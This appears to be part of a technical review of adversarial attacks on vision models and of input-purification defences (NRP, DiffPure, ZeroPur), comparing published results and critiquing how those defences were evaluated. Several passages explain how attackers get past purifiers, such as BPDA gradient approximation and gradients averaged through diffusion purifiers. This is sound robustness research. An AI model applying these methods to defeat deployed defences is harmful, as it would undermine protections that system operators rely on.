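| DI²-FGSM | 15.8 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
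| NAA | 22.9 | 37.0 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| ILA++ | 18.2 | 34.6 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| ILPD | 25.3 | 50.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |

ILPD, the strongest attack, more than doubles the basic attack's success rate on Inception-v3 and more than quadruples it on EfficientNet-B0, but adds at most 2.3 points on ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Li and colleagues don't describe how the four targets were trained. The Inception-v3 is probably the single-step adversarially trained model, which the software library they used distributes. They took the robust ResNet-50 and DeiT-S from a separate project that compares the robustness of transformers and CNNs.

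The last two columns are the most informative for the convolutional explanation. Among ordinary models, ILPD fooled a second ResNet-50 on 84.0% of images and the transformer DeiT-B on 21.5%. Among the robust models, the large advantage of attacking another ResNet disappeared, with ILPD fooling ResNet-50 on 11.4% of images and DeiT-S on 11.9%. The robust ResNet is slightly harder to fool than the robust transformer in all five rows, though the differences are too small to mean much.

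However, most of the success in those two columns may have little to do with transfer. The basic attack fooled the robust DeiT-S more often than the ordinary DeiT-B (10.6% against 4.0%). DeiT-S is smaller, and robust models tend to be less confident, so many of their correct answers may have small margins that almost any disturbance can overturn. A test with random noise would show how much of the 9% to 12% is due to these small margins.

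These comparisons rule out the strongest convolutional explanation, that sharing an architecture is enough for an attack to transfer. Convolution could still lead ordinary training towards similar fragile features. Adversarial training could remove those features from a CNN, and attacks from ordinary CNNs would then fail against it even if this weaker explanation were correct.

The linear example also suggests that a robust ConvNeXt could use the same features as an ordinary one but respond to them less strongly, so that a well-aimed perturbation is too small to change its answer. The success rate can't distinguish this from a real loss of shared features. Separating the two would require estimating ρ by dividing the fall in the target's margin under a transferred perturbation by the fall under a white-box perturbation of the same size. If convolution matters among robust models, that ratio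 should be higher for a robust ConvNeXt than for a robust Swin when the source is a ResNet.

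## Tests behind denoisers and purifiers

Unlike adversarial training, a purifier does not change the model's weights. If the original model computes f(x), the protected system computes f(P(x)), where P is the purifier. Because P takes in an image and returns an image, developers can put the same purifier in front of a classifier, detector or captioner of any architecture.

The purifier is often a convolutional network. An attacker who can make it return a badly distorted image harms any model that receives the image, so the purifier could expose a transformer to attacks it would otherwise resist.

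### How the neural representation purifier learns

Naseer and colleagues trained their neural representation purifier (NRP) with the help of two other networks. One is a VGG classifier with fixed weights, which supplies the features. The other is a critic, which learns to tell clean images from purified ones. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a clean, unlabelled image x from COCO.
2. Run the feature-distance attack on the VGG network to get an attacked image x′.
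3. Pass x′ through the purifier to get P(x′).
4. Adjust the purifier to lower the loss below, then update the critic.

L = L_feat + 0.01 · L_img + 0.005 · L_adv

L_feat is the mean absolute difference between the VGG features of x and those of P(x′). L_img is the pixel distance between the two images, which encourages smooth results. L_adv rewards the purifier for fooling the critic, which helps restore fine texture. The feature term matters most, since training did not reach a useful result without it. Leaving out the pixel term weakened the defence only slightly.

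Image-restoration networks often add the input directly to the output, so they only have to learn the correction. Naseer and colleagues left out this connection because it could carry the perturbation into the output. They trained their network on 25,000 images for 28 hours on four GPUs. This took far less computation than adversarially training the ResNet-152 in their comparison.

### Three tasks with and without the purifier

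The main cross-task test used CDA, the generator trained against a classifier's final output. The table gives results for a budget of 16, with columns named after the generator's training images. Total-variation smoothing, included for comparison, replaces the image with a similar one whose neighbouring pixels differ less.

| Target and measure | Defence | No attack | ImageNet | Comics | Paintings |
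|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ensemble-trained), accuracy | None | 97.8 | 30.9 | 56.6 | 23.7 |
| | Smoothing | 93.1 | 30.2 | 77.2 | 27.4 |
| | NRP | 95.6 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, detection mAP | None | 59.9 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| | Smoothing | 54.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 21.5 |
| | NRP | 54.4 | 50.3 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, segmentation mAP | None | 56.8 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
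| | Smoothing | 50.8 | 13.2 | 26.6 | 19.8 |
| | NRP | 51.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

Models score almost as well on attacked images purified by NRP as on clean images. NRP works for several tasks, although one Mask R-CNN produced both the detection and the segmentation results.

CDA may be easy to clean up. If a generator adds similar patterns to many images, a purifier can learn to recognise them. NRP did less well against the label-based attack TI-DIM when Naseer and colleagues computed the attack on four convolutional networks at once. TI-DIM still succeeded on 31.9% of images with NRP, compared with 74.5% to 84.9% with the seven other input-cleaning defences they tested.

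Naseer and colleagues' approach lowers performance on clean images in their own results, although they write that it does not. Mask R-CNN loses about 5.5 points of mAP on clean images in both tasks. On the full ImageNet validation set, a ResNet-152's accuracy drops from 78.3% to about 73.5% behind a version of NRP that also adds random noise.

### Is the test circular?

NRP was trained to undo a label-free feature attack computed on a VGG network, and its training used features from the same network to measure how well it restored each image. A high score against this attack would mainly show that the training had worked. Naseer and colleagues report no such score. They show example images, some attacked through the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they measure NRP's performance only against attacks on a classifier's output.

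The results therefore aren't circular, but they don't show how well NRP removes dispersion reduction or the Feature Disruptive Attack. NRP would probably do well against feature attacks from VGG networks, but that would be little evidence that it works against feature attacks from other sources.

Training NRP on the feature attack helped it protect against other attacks. Naseer and colleagues also trained one purifier to remove random noise and another to remove single-step label-based perturbations, and both protected the classifier less well than NRP against the four-network attack. NRP learned to remove both perturbations that disrupt VGG's features and perturbations that attack the outputs of other convolutional networks, so the two kinds must have something in common. But all the sources and targets in these tests were convolutional, so what the perturbations share could be specific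 to CNNs.

Later results for NRP are less favourable. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports a success rate above 86.5% against NRP with a newer transfer attack. The gap from 31.9% is large, though the classifier behind the purifier may have been different. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) found that NRP worked on ImageNet but appeared ineffective on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The suggested reason is that NRP was trained on COCO's much larger photographs.

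### Attackers who know about NRP

The attacks so far ignored the purifier. To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel before purification. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) estimates this for defences whose gradients are missing or unhelpful. The attacker runs the image through the purifier as usual but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged:

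∂L(f(P(x′))) / ∂x′ ≈ ∂L(f(z)) / ∂z, evaluated at z = P(x′)

In one test, Naseer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew NRP's training data and method but not its weights. The attacker trained a substitute purifier, put it in front of a ResNet-152 and combined BPDA with TI-DIM. The attack succeeded on 16.1% or 18.8% of images, depending on the substitute's design, against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 protected by NRP. TI-DIM from the same ResNet-152 had succeeded on 17.8% without taking the purifier into account, so knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker.

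This could mean NRP is robust, but the attack was also weaker than it needed to be. The attacker owned the substitute, an ordinary neural network, and could have computed its exact gradient instead of treating it as if it did nothing. The attack also ran for only ten steps.

The same objection applies to their white-box test, in which a ResNet-152 behind NRP kept 63.0% accuracy at a budget of 16. The attacker again used BPDA with ten steps and targeted a random wrong class.

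### Pixel restoration behind NRP

Malik and colleagues put NRP in front of CNNs and vision transformers and attacked them with their label-free pixel restoration method. They plotted the average accuracy of each family and concluded that their attack was consistently more successful than the earlier autoencoder attack. This held whether the autoencoders were trained on a few ImageNet images or on COCO, paintings or comics.

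Their conclusion ranks two attacks on models protected by the same purifier, NRP. It doesn't show how much damage NRP prevented or whether it protected transformers better than CNNs. Comparing transformers with CNNs would be useful here because NRP cleans an attacked image the same way for every target, so any difference in how much it helps must come from how the targets respond to the remaining perturbation.

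Pixel restoration may also be unusually good at getting past NRP. Its source model is a convolutional network trained to restore attacked images, as NRP was, and the attack makes that restoration fail. The perturbation might therefore disrupt the purifier itself, even though the attacker did not take NRP into account.

### Feature attacks after simple transformations

Ganeshan and colleagues measured how well their Feature Disruptive Attack survives eight simple transformations. They computed the perturbations on Inception-ResNet-v2 with a budget of 16, transformed the attacked images, and tested them on the same network, so the perturbations did not have to transfer to another network. The table gives fooling rates in percent and includes, for comparison, two of the PGD attacks from their tests on adversarially trained models.

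| Transformation | Feature Disruptive Attack | PGD | PGD, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 98.2 | 81.9 | 42.9 |
| JPEG compression | 96.2 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian filter | 92.9 | 81.9 | 37.0 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 91.8 | 73.9 | 40.9 |
| Median filter | 70.9 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
| Bilateral filter (smooths but keeps edges) | 70.2 | 54.5 | 19.2 |
| Quilting (rebuilds the image from clean patches) | 56.6 | 38.4 | 24.1 |
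| Total-variation smoothing | 55.7 | 39.0 | 17.7 |

The label-free attack is the strongest in every row. Its lead over PGD is wider behind most of the transformations than without a defence, where it changed 99.6% of this network's answers and PGD changed 94.2% at a budget of only 4. The label-free attack moves the features further than is necessary to change the answer, so enough disruption may remain after a filter weakens the perturbation.

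The fooling rate also counts labels that the transformation alone would have changed. The margin attack's fooling rates, 17.7% after smoothing and 24.1% after quilting, give a rough upper limit on the share of such labels. The Feature Disruptive Attack's rates are 38 and 33 percentage points higher.

Ganeshan and colleagues call these white-box results, but the attacker seems to have had full access only to the classifier. The large drops after smoothing and quilting suggest that the search left out the transformations. An attacker who included them would probably do better.

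Naseer and colleagues ran a similar test in which the attack did have to transfer. They repeated their VGG-16 feature-distance attack on RetinaNet and SegNet-Basic, but transformed the attacked images before passing them to the models. The table gives RetinaNet's mAP and the share of pixels that SegNet-Basic labelled correctly.

| Transformation | RetinaNet, clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | SegNet, clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
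|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 32.6 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 49.6 | 20.7 | 4.7 | 77.3 | 51.8 | 32.4 |
| Median filter | 43.5 | 19.6 | 5.1 | 75.7 | 49.2 | 30.5 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 42.8 | 32.2 | 9.6 | 70.4 | 59.5 | 34.6 |

JPEG compression and median filtering give no protection and also lower the score on clean images. Smoothing works much better at the smaller attack budget. At a budget of 8, RetinaNet keeps 75% of the score it gets on smoothed clean images, but at 16 it keeps only 22%.

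Both tables show that feature attacks still work after JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail. At a budget of 16, these perturbations must contain enough coarse structure to be effective without that detail.

### Diffusion-based purifiers

Since 2022, the standard purifier for comparison has been DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise step by step). *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes two stages. The defender mixes the attacked image with random noise, then runs the diffusion model to remove it. In the usual notation, the noisy image is

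x_t = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

where z is random noise and a smaller a means more noise. With a = 0.8, for example, a perturbation of 16 shrinks to about 14, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 57 on the same 0 to 255 scale. DiffPure's developers proved that noisy clean images and noisy attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But the noise also hides details of the photograph, which the diffusion model then has to invent.

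When a network averages over neighbouring pixels, it tends to cancel out noise but not coarse patterns. Feature perturbations that survive JPEG compression might therefore also survive diffusion better than fine-grained ones, but recent evaluations mostly use other attacks. *NatADiff* (2025), for example, tested simple transformations and DiffPure against seven attacks, none of them a label-free feature attack. The defences stopped PGD but had little effect on NatADiff's own method, which generates new adversarial images with a diffusion model.

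Diffusion purifiers look weaker when the attacker takes them into account. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with a stronger adaptive attack and measured 45.83% robust accuracy (accuracy under attack), compared with 71.29% as originally reported and 51.13% under the best earlier evaluation method. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, also concludes that attacks that compute gradients through the whole denoising process can break these defences.

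Such tests take a lot of compute, which may be why many papers leave them out. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that trained a separate network to imitate the purifier. The attack took about 2,000 GPU hours, and the researchers tried it on only 100 images. The purifier's randomness also causes some errors on images that the system otherwise classifies correctly, so a single run can overstate an attack's success.

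Running DiffPure also takes roughly 160 to 210 times as much computation as running NRP, according to *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*.

Like NRP, DiffPure depends on the images it learned from. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that its robust accuracy was 89.45% on CIFAR-10 but 69.0% when the same purifier protected a CIFAR-100 classifier. Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect purifier, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

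### Purification without training

*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cleans the image using the protected classifier's own features, so it needs no trained purifier. It first changes the pixels to make the image's features more like those of a blurred copy. In the second stage, it measures how this shifted the features at several layers and pushes the original image's features further in the same direction, with a penalty for moving too far. This stage closely resembles the Intermediate Level Attack, but it uses the feature shift to repair an image instead of damaging it.

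With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a budget of 4, ZeroPur kept 67.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. A plain Gaussian blur kept 60.4%, far above the 40.6% of the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. That gap reflects the test more than the strength of blurring, because an attack on an adversarially trained model targets the whole defence, while Liu and colleagues apparently attacked the classifier without its purifier.

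Liu and colleagues also ran BPDA attacks that included ZeroPur. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, accuracy with ZeroPur fell to 39.5% for a ResNet-18 and 34.4% for a wider ResNet, compared with nearly 70% for both under AutoAttack. They acknowledge that ZeroPur is weaker against such attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested only ResNets, and all their attacks used a classification loss. A label-free feature attack would be a demanding test because ZeroPur uses the target's features to find the direction back towards the original image. If the attack has ruined those features, the blurred copy may not provide that direction. In their failed examples, the first stage had often started in the wrong direction, which fits this concern.

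### One attack against many purifiers

An attacker may not need to know which purifier a target uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that a range of purifiers, including DiffPure, protect well against ordinary PGD. It then computes a PGD-style attack through a single diffusion purifier, averaging gradients over the purifier's random outcomes. The perturbations transfer to other diffusion purifiers, to filters and compression, and to models with no purifier. They are also more effective than several attacks designed specifically against diffusion purifiers.

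The result resembles the one for slightly robust source models, perhaps for the same reason. Computing dispersion reduction or the Feature Disruptive Attack through a purifier would test whether label-free attacks also benefit. Testing the resulting adversarial images on undefended transformers would show whether they also transfer more easily between architectures.
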